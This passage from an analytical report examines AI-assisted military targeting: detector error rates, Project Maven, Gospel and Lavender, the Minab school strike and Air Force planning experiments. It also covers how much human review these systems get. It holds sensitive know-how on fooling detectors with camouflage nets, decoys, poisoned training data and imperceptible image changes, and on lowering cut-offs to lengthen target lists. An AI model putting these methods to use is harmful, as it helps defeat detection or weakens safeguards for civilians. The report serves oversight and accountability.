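The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many alerts the analysts can check. Developers often use a formula to choose instead. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, for example, chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The strict setting has an F1 score of 0.74 and the middle one 0.46, yet the strict setting misses three times as many targets. F1 gives false alerts and missed targets equal weight, though few commanders would consider them equally bad.

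The share of correct alerts also depends on how common targets are in the area. If only 5 of the 10,000 objects are targets, the middle setting produces about 104 alerts, of which 4 per cent are correct. If 500 are targets, 83 per cent of the alerts are correct. Analysts who learned to trust a detector while watching an armoured column would therefore be badly misled if they trusted it as much over a quiet farming district.

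Missed objects are most dangerous when an officer uses the detector to confirm that nobody is near a target. If the software misses a person there, the lack of a detection looks like evidence that the strike is safe.

### Project Maven's first detectors

Before Maven, according to Allen, a team working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of one drone's data, and nobody looked at most of the rest. Bateman and Manson (2026) say in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that five people might watch video feeds all day and still miss a lot. So a detector that misses a fifth of the vehicles still adds something when nobody would have watched the footage, but it may not when it replaces an attentive analyst.

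Maven began in April 2017, and its first algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. In Somalia they ran at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

The software processed each frame of video separately, so it might detect a vehicle in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the boxes marking objects flicker on and off. There were also far too many boxes, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. Maven then sent someone who knew the analysts' work, and the team began to adjust details such as the shape of the marker. A hollow box leaves the object visible, whereas a solid blob can hide whether a person is carrying a weapon or a farm tool on the shoulder.

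The operators later found the detector useful at times. During a live raid, it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Software with that error rate can still be useful, since the middle setting in the table has the same fault, but nobody could sensibly have acted on a box without looking at the picture.

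Allen gave a much more favourable account in December 2017, reporting strong praise from the intelligence analysts using Maven against Islamic State. The analysts may have had better results than the operators in Somalia, but Allen was writing within weeks of the first deployment, while Manson had years of hindsight and hundreds of interviews.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, describes both errors and a success in object detection. Early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the software mislabelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. On another occasion, just before a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. It had taken the analyst 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second. This is a good argument for using detectors to protect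 civilians, though one clip is not enough to estimate how often the software would miss them.

### The Barisha strike

In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, that most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound and that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle.

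The survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were killed. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

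If Barakat's account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat, which detection alone cannot establish. The label Maven gave the vehicle is not public, nor is what else the commander saw before ordering the attack. Maven's part in the raid became known only through Manson's book. A lower miss rate would not have helped these men, because they came under attack after the software detected what a human had missed.

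### Did civilian harm rise in Somalia because of AI?

Shabibi's analysis also compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. Airwars builds its records from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents, as The Intercept (2020) described. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the results:

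| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. If the fractions represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

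The comparison cannot separate the effects of AI from those of changes in strike policy. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

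The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes two policies. A better comparison would use only those nine months and the period after December 2017. This would hold the designation constant but leave few strikes to count. Even then, the arrival of the software is a poor measure of its use, because the operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, which makes significant conclusions close to impossible, according to the analysis itself.

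Adjusting for the number of strikes would not isolate the full effect of AI. Maven was meant to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, some of the additional strikes, and the deaths they caused, were an effect of the software.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 that the US has confirmed or for which the evidence is at least fair. The analysis counts at least 104 in four years alone, so it probably includes allegations with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since revised its records. US forces had confirmed five deaths in the whole campaign.

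The article still supports a narrower finding, that the public record contains no sign that introducing Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. This counts against claims that it did. Palantir, which now supplies the Maven Smart System (the platform that combines detections with other intelligence), replied that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. The reply does not address the Somali figures, and Palantir had no role in Maven when the first detectors reached Somalia. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

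### Accuracy in new places and bad weather

Maven's detectors lost much of their accuracy whenever the scenery changed. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The software failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so it could not help assess damage. Scores recovered after the US collected new satellite images and contractors retrained the models, but this took time during the opening phase of the war.

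These percentages are hard to interpret, because none of the accounts specifies whether "accuracy" means the share of targets found or the share of alerts that were right. Manson also reports that the Maven team had no figure for human accuracy for comparison. Maven's rate of false detections is easier to use. Long after it arrived in Ukraine, the system still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. For a brigade searching 500 square kilometres, that would be 5,000 false alerts, or about 28 hours of work at 20 seconds each.

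Armed forces publish little about their current detectors. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at European defence laboratories and companies, has the best recent figures. The researchers ran eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of unpublished military video from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. The best came close to 30 per cent average precision, a measure that combines misses and false detections across all thresholds and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground, and every model still had difficulty with small objects seen from the air. A force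 that trains on its own footage should do considerably better, so the low scores are a warning mainly for buyers who expect a commercial product to work without such training.

Some conditions degrade detectors much more than others. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added simulated smoke, dust, rain, darkness and other conditions to aerial photographs and tested three detectors. On one of their two image collections, the detectors found at most 11 per cent fewer people in rain than in clear conditions. When the light was reduced to that of a dim dusk, none of the three found anyone in either collection. Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped, since a measure covering all thresholds showed the same collapse. On 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people.

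Military drones usually carry infrared cameras, so the night result does not transfer directly to them. But infrared works less well at hours when a vehicle and the ground around it reach the same temperature. Another result from the same test is more troubling for supervisors, because an officer could not have predicted it by looking at the images. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39 per cent of people in one of these conditions and 6 per cent in the other.

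An enemy will also try to cause errors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a collection of mostly close-up photographs in which vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral covers remain clearly visible, but the covers hide the details that distinguish similar types. A detector would probably draw a correct box around such a vehicle but give it the wrong label. From a drone at high altitude, the same netting might well prevent detection too. Allen warned in 2017 of subtler methods, such as corrupting training data or making changes to an image that people cannot see but that reliably fool the software. A plywood decoy tank is easier to use against a moving drone than these methods, but an analyst who inspects the image has a chance of spotting the decoy.

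### What an analyst can still check

Reviewing the raw footage is the only complete protection against missed objects, provided the system keeps it and someone has time to watch it. A random sample of the objects that received no alert can easily miss the targets among them. With the middle threshold in the earlier example, about 9,855 objects receive no alert, and five of them are targets. An analyst who inspects 500 of the 9,855 at random has a 77 per cent chance of finding none of the five. A unit would learn more by parking 20 of its own vehicles in the search area, some under nets and some at dusk, and counting how many the software finds.

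The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the staff uses it. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the camera and its errors are independent. If the staff accepts only objects that both sensors flag, false alerts fall from about 100 to one, but missed targets rise from 5 to between 9 and 10. If it accepts objects that either sensor flags, it will usually miss one target or none, but false alerts rise to about 200. Many units will point the second sensor only at what the first has flagged, which removes false alerts but recovers no missed targets. Real errors are seldom independent, since a good decoy may fool both sensors.

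The confidence threshold is the most powerful control and the easiest to overlook. An analyst who can lower it for a few minutes may see the low-confidence detections it was hiding, but one who receives only the alerts may not know that a threshold exists. The person who sets it needs miss rates for the terrain, light and weather of the mission. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, has begun to accredit detection models using a standard "model card" that summarises a model's uses and test results. It had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, when MeriTalk reported on the scheme. If a card gives only an overall accuracy figure, an officer flying a drone at dusk cannot tell from it how often the model misses objects in that light.

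## Combining intelligence and nominating targets

A detector labels what appears in an image, but a label such as "lorry" is not in itself a reason to attack. The reason usually comes from other material, such as an intercepted call, an informant's report or an old record of who uses a building. Fusion software combines this material into a judgement about a person or place. Many systems then nominate the highest-scoring people and places for attack, which takes these systems from stage 2 to the edge of stage 3.

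### From separate reports to a ranked list

Suppose a warehouse stands on the edge of a town. A satellite image shows lorries at its gate at night, an aircraft has picked up a military radio nearby, and an informant has mentioned "the store by the canal". The software first turns each item into an entry with a place, a time and a source, then matches entries that seem to concern the same object. If the radio's position is known only to within 300 metres, the signal could have come from any of a dozen buildings, so linking it to the warehouse is a guess, even though the link looks like a fact on the screen.

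Next comes the score. Armed forces do not publish their formulas, but a textbook method shows how evidence adds up. It starts with the odds that any such building is a rocket store and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each source, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up at real stores than at other buildings:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose one warehouse in 100 is a rocket store, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Likelihood ratios of 10 for the image, 5 for the radio signal and 4 for the informant raise the odds to 200 to 99, a probability of 67 per cent. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent. If the informant was repeating news of the radio signal, the factor of 4 must be removed, and the probability drops to 34 per cent. To notice the repetition, an analyst needs access to the informant's report, not just a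 summary such as "three sources, 67 per cent".

In machine-learning programs, nobody sets the ratios by hand, so it is even harder to see whether the program has counted the same fact twice.

The order of the list may also reflect importance. For example, the software might value a command post at 10 points and a lorry park at 3, then multiply each value by the probability that the identification is correct. A possible command post at 60 per cent would score 6, and a lorry park at 95 per cent would score 2.85. The command post would be listed first, and an officer who assumed that the first target was the most certain would be wrong.

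### Labels, cut-offs and dates

Developers choose the examples from which a program learns what a target looks like. Israel's Gospel proposes buildings and other sites for attack. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America found in its after-action report on the May 2021 war in Gaza that the system had data on what was a target but lacked data on what was not, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they examined and rejected. Training data of this kind includes many rocket stores but few warehouses that merely looked like one. Israel may have corrected this since.

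Someone also has to choose the score above which a name or place goes on the list. Suppose 10,000 people score above 0.9, and 95 per cent of them are fighters. Another 10,000 score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 70 per cent of those are fighters. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the list and raises the number of wrongly listed people from 500 to 3,500. The whole list is still 82.5 per cent right, even though 30 per cent of the added people are wrongly listed. A commander who is short of targets can get thousands more this way without any new intelligence.

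The age of the data is easy to lose when sources are combined. A single undated score can draw on both a building record from 2012 and an image from this morning. Developers could give older evidence less weight, but no single rule suits every object, because a bunker may remain a bunker for thirty years while a mobile launcher can leave within the hour. Even a date on the screen can mislead if it records the last edit to the entry, such as a spelling correction, rather than the last observation of the building.

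### Maven Smart System

The most widely used American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the detectors of Project Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes what such systems do, with Maven as the main model. The software takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather and logistics data, and sometimes social media or military chat. An officer directing a corps's artillery might receive a list of likely threats, the priority of each and a suggestion of which unit should fire. The software can also write the order assigning the target and send it to that unit, so one screen can cover all four stages.

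The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, but the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, had licences. According to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the Pentagon was by then pushing to make Maven a formal programme of record. That status normally gives a system lasting funding.

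The Decoder reports that Maven also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, during the 2026 war with Iran, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) gives about the same number for the targets that American and Israeli forces struck that day. Both figures can be right, but the suggested and struck targets would be the same only if the two forces had attacked everything Claude suggested and little else, so someone may have confused suggestions with strikes.

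It is also unclear what "suggested" means. A language model could extract places and dates from written reports, answer an analyst's questions, or draft the text of a nomination that other software had scored. The analyst would need to check different things in each case. For example, a model that drafts summaries might shorten "listed in 2012 as a naval facility" to "a naval facility", which reads better but omits the date that should have made an analyst suspicious.

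### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known argument for Maven is that it lets far fewer people do the same targeting work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their 2026 brief opens with this comparison and treats it as a benchmark for two other tasks, ammunition resupply and planning air sorties. Emelia Probasco had already studied the corps's use of Maven in 2024, in joint work by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

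The comparison is reasonable evidence that the software saves labour, but probably not that AI alone reduces it a hundredfold. The 2003 staff was running an invasion, whereas the brief describes the later result as a demonstration. Networks, digital maps and weapons also improved in the 19 years between them. One function listed in the brief, connecting to existing systems so that nobody has to enter the same information twice, needs no AI.

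The effect on supervision depends on what the other 1,980 people used to do. The corps lost little if most of them copied coordinates from one system into another, but it lost much of its protection against error if many of them compared sources and questioned each other's conclusions. A headcount doesn't record which work they did or how many bad nominations each staff let through. Without the number of bad nominations, nobody can tell whether the 20 did the same work or only produced the same number of targets.

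The smaller staff of twenty, working twelve-hour shifts, keeps ten analysts on duty round the clock. Together the ten have 10 × 1,440 = 14,400 minutes a day to divide among the nominations they review. The table compares them with a staff of 2,000 working the same shifts.

| Nominations a day | Working time for each, staff of 20 | Working time for each, staff of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 240 hours |
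| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 24 hours |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 4.8 hours |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that analysts spend their whole shift reviewing, without breaks or handovers. If two analysts must examine each nomination separately, the time available for each check halves, to 7.2 minutes at 1,000 nominations a day and 1.4 minutes at 5,000.

A sensible staff would spend more time on difficult cases than on plain ones. At 1,000 cases a day, the ten analysts could spend five minutes on each of 800 plain cases, such as tanks in a moving column, and 52 minutes on each of the other 200. But someone has to sort the cases first. If the staff relies on the software's score to do this, a building with an outdated record but a high confidence score will get only five minutes of review.

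### The Gospel, Lavender and the twenty-second review

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender in the same broad category as Maven because all four gather and sift intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets, but they add that the systems differ substantially. Gospel and Lavender have caused by far the most controversy.

An analyst decides which of the Gospel's proposals to pass on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its targeting division, once activated in the May 2021 war, produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. But only around 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that 11-day war came from the Gospel, or about 18 a day. Kohavi's figure is therefore a poor measure of what the software itself contributed. He may have been counting everything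 the division's hundreds of staff produced, including targets that Israel never attacked.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian, that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said the army approved Lavender's wide use after a check of a sample found it 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it. Mistakes were probably more common near the cut-off for inclusion.

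One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", handling dozens a day, and feeling like a mere stamp of approval. Another defended the practice, saying that a junior militant did not justify much manpower in wartime, which meant accepting the software's margin of error. Sources also described pressure to produce more targets.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. The military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a target and the military's additional restrictions.

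The two accounts are partly compatible. A directive can require an independent examination even if some officers, under pressure, spend only 20 seconds on it. The phrase "at this stage" also leaves room for further checks before or after. Logs of how long reviewers kept each file open and how often they rejected one could settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published any. Detailed testimony from six officers is credible evidence that very short reviews took place, but it cannot establish how common they were.

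The testimony undermines one common explanation, that there were too many targets to spend longer reviewing each one. Fifty names at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. An officer who spends 17 minutes of a full shift on this task has other duties, or superiors who see little value in a longer review. More analysts would not have helped much if the army had already decided that junior militants did not merit the effort.

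The output can also simplify other judgements. A senior Israeli military source told The Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and showed the answer as green, yellow or red. Somebody chose the cut-off for each colour. If yellow began at 25 per cent of residents remaining, for example, a building with 200 residents would show green with 48 still inside.

### The war with Iran

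The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior American officials said that the platform identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to O'Connor, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of about 430 a day.

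These figures are for strikes, not nominations, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, surely had more than ten analysts. Staffs also prepare many fixed targets before a war begins. It is therefore impossible to calculate from these figures how long anyone spent on a given site. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, but he did not say how long. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has insisted that humans will always make the final decision, while praising AI for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds.

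Cooper warned Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, sources told Axios. Israel's air force had the same problem in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, and the Israeli military set up the targeting division in 2019 partly to solve it. An official told The Guardian that after October 2023 the military began treating the homes of junior Hamas members as targets, which it had not done in earlier operations. Running out of good targets ought to raise the question of whether more strikes are useful, but software that can always supply a longer list makes that question easier to put off.

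### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Independent investigators gave their results to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. Its official source said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.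 The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

At a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Because this was testimony from critics rather than the result of an inquiry, it is weaker evidence about the causes of the strike than the leaked findings.

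The accounts agree that the error began with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which still coded the school building as military. This is the best-supported part of the story because outlets with different sources have reported it. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was put up, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was also added on the asphalt, and the school had had an online presence for years.

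People then missed several chances to correct the record. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates without checking the record against current images.

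Maven's part is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. The sources are anonymous, and people under investigation may prefer to blame the software. It is also unclear whether Maven picked the building out of the database or only ranked a target that officers had already prepared.

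On this evidence, the error about the school came from a false record, which the software processed as designed. A detector that mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher makes a different kind of error. Staff working without AI could have made the same mistake as the software. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location.

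The software's design may still have contributed. A current satellite image showed a school, and a platform that takes in imagery could have checked the record against it and raised a warning. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes so that Maven can reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. If engineers could add such checks within seven months, they could probably have added them before the war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them.

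Speed may have contributed too. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. In those hours, someone might have questioned the site, or the staff might have spent the time copying the false record by hand. Haste is a weak excuse, because the United States chose the day the war began and officers could have looked at a fixed site like a school weeks earlier.

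### What reviewers can still check

Reviewers need to see the sources behind a nomination and when someone last observed each fact. At Minab, "military facility, last confirmed 2012" (the year is invented) would have given reviewers a reason to check again, which "military facility" alone did not. Opening the sources also reveals errors like the one at the warehouse, where two reports were counted as three.

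They also need to know the cut-off and who can change it. If the staff lowers the cut-off to lengthen the list, the added names need more scrutiny than the earlier ones, but a longer list leaves less time to check each name.

Independent verification has to use sources outside the chain that produced the nomination. A military map drawn from the same database would also have labeled the school a base, whereas a recent satellite image or the school's own web pages would have exposed the error. Such a check might take an analyst five or ten minutes, so ten analysts on duty could check 1,000 nominations a day but not 5,000. The staff can also have software make the comparison and send only the contradictions to a person, as Central Command now seems to be doing. This will catch many outdated records, but it adds another program, and nobody will see the records it misses.

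Finally, reviewers can reject a nomination. Rejecting it does little good if the error stays in the database, and Maven cannot by itself correct the military's authoritative records. A school that an analyst removes from today's list may reappear tomorrow, when a colleague is on duty. Developers also need the rejected cases as examples of what is not a target. The Gospel lacked such examples in 2021.

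A commander can test whether the reviews work by having a separate team spend two hours checking each nomination in a random sample of those approved. A sample of 50 would take 100 hours. If 10 per cent of approved nominations were wrong, the audit would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance of drawing a sample with no errors would be about half a per cent. If 1 per cent were wrong, which at 1,000 approvals a day would mean ten wrong targets daily, the sample would contain no errors 61 per cent of the time.

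## Proposing courses of action

A course of action sets out how, when and with what to attack a nominated target, or proposes a better way to achieve the commander's aim. Staffs normally prepare several, compare them and recommend one. Software that does this work belongs to stage 3.

### From a commander's intent to a list of options

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river bridge before dawn. The staff gives the system this aim, the available forces (four aircraft and a rocket battery) and constraints such as the fuel on hand and a ban on flying over the nearby town.

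A search program builds plans by combining the available options. Five weapons, four routes, six departure times and three kinds of escort give 360 combinations. The program discards any that break a constraint, such as an aircraft's fuel limit, and scores the rest. Real problems can have billions of combinations, in which case the program tests only those that look promising and may miss the best one.

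The software can score each plan by simulating it many times against a model of the enemy, randomly determining whether a radar detects the aircraft or a bomb hits. If the bridge closes in 820 of 1,000 runs, the screen may show an 82 per cent chance of success. But if the enemy moved an anti-aircraft battery last night and nobody updated the model, all 1,000 runs use its old position.

Language models write plans as text. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a system that includes military doctrine in the model's prompt. Commanders enter the mission as text or images and receive courses of action within seconds. A fluent plan may still be impossible to carry out, for example because it sends an aircraft to refuel from a tanker that does not exist. Some designers therefore add a separate check. In *IFPV* (2026), several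 language-model agents turn the commander's intent into a sequence of actions, and another module tests the plan. This system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent over plans that a language model wrote in a single step. The comparison did not include human planners.

To rank the plans, the software needs a formula. A simple one for the bridge would be

score = p − λr

where p is the probability that the bridge closes, r is the probability of losing a crew, and λ states how bad that loss is compared with failing to close the bridge. Suppose an air strike has p = 0.90 and r = 0.10, and a rocket attack has p = 0.75 and r = 0.01. If λ is 1, the air strike wins by 0.80 to 0.74. If λ is 3, the rockets win by 0.72 to 0.60. The order changes at about 1.7. No amount of data can reveal the right value of λ, which is a judgement for the commander, but a developer may have set it months earlier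 as a default.

### Choosing from the machine's menu

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team behind a series of planning experiments, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that he wants computers to help give commanders a "menu of decisions". A commander using such a menu would still make the choice, but the menu would limit the options.

Suppose a commander's troops will need a bridge next week, but nobody entered that into the software. The software offers ten plans, all of which destroy the bridge. The commander may compare them carefully and still choose a bad one, because the list doesn't include blocking the approach road or waiting.

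Human staffs also frame choices, and some have presented the plan they favour alongside two unworkable ones. But a commander can ask a planner what the staff rejected and why. Software can provide similar information if its designers make it record the rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them.

A list of proposed actions can also broaden the options that operators consider. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in one of the Air Force experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed sensors on something. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He had little training in what the other services' equipment could do, so the software's list included options he would probably have missed.

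### The DASH experiments of 2025

The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one step of battle management, and military crews then work with and without it.

The DASH 2 experiment in July 2025 dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department said the software was about as accurate as people.

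Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on Ohlund's team, was more cautious. He recalled in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle; in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he gave the example of choosing infrared-guided weapons for a cloudy day.

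Both accounts can be true, since people also make mistakes. But when the software produces a hundred times as many plans, the same error rate results in many more flawed ones. If 30 per cent are flawed, a crew's three plans will include about one flawed plan, and the software's 300 will include about 90.

DASH 3 followed in September, with American, Canadian and British crews. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the machines were up to 90 per cent faster than people and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes, which does not quite match Ohlund's description of plans in under one.

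The comparison is between the best machine and people in general. Choosing the best of several systems after the test overstates its performance. If seven tools each had a true viability rate of 85 per cent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 per cent by chance. Chance cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but a fair test would also report results for the typical tool and the best human crew.

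The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The published accounts do not state how many plans the evaluators scored, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Evaluators who helped run the programme might have unintentionally scored the software's plans more generously.

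Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the crews often forgot or misremembered them. The company with the 97 per cent score had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. War is also unfamiliar and stressful, so the result is still useful. It is good evidence that well-prepared software keeps track of new data better than a tired crew, but weak evidence that it plans better than experienced staff doing familiar work.

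The 97 per cent figure also comes from DASH 3, whose simulation did not fully include weather, the factor behind the known errors in DASH 2. Organisers introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so a tool that recommends infrared weapons under cloud could still have scored well. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but he said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

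A commander carries out only one plan, so the share of viable plans is an incomplete measure. If a crew offers three plans and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is, but the crew still has to recognise it. A better measure would be how often crews choose a sound plan with and without the software.

In a later experiment, in May 2026, tools from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action in one workflow. An air battle manager told DefenseScoop that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken. As with the crane lorry, a plan can be viable even if it is built on a wrong label. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the next sprint, in which the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the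 scenario and set problems with no perfect answer. The Air Force's account gives no accuracy figures for the sprint.

### Supervising the criteria

A person reading 6,000 plans in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. At a minute each, the 300 plans for a single problem would take five hours. In practice, the officer reads a handful from the top of the list, so the ranking criteria determine which plans go unread. Supervision then consists largely of setting and checking those criteria.

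Having officers report faults to a tool's developers can work well, because plans from one program tend to share their faults. In DASH 2, a single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90, so at least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations had the same cause. If an officer notices that a plan uses an infrared weapon under cloud, rejecting the plan won't keep the fault out of the next one, but the developers can add a rule about cloud that removes it from every plan.

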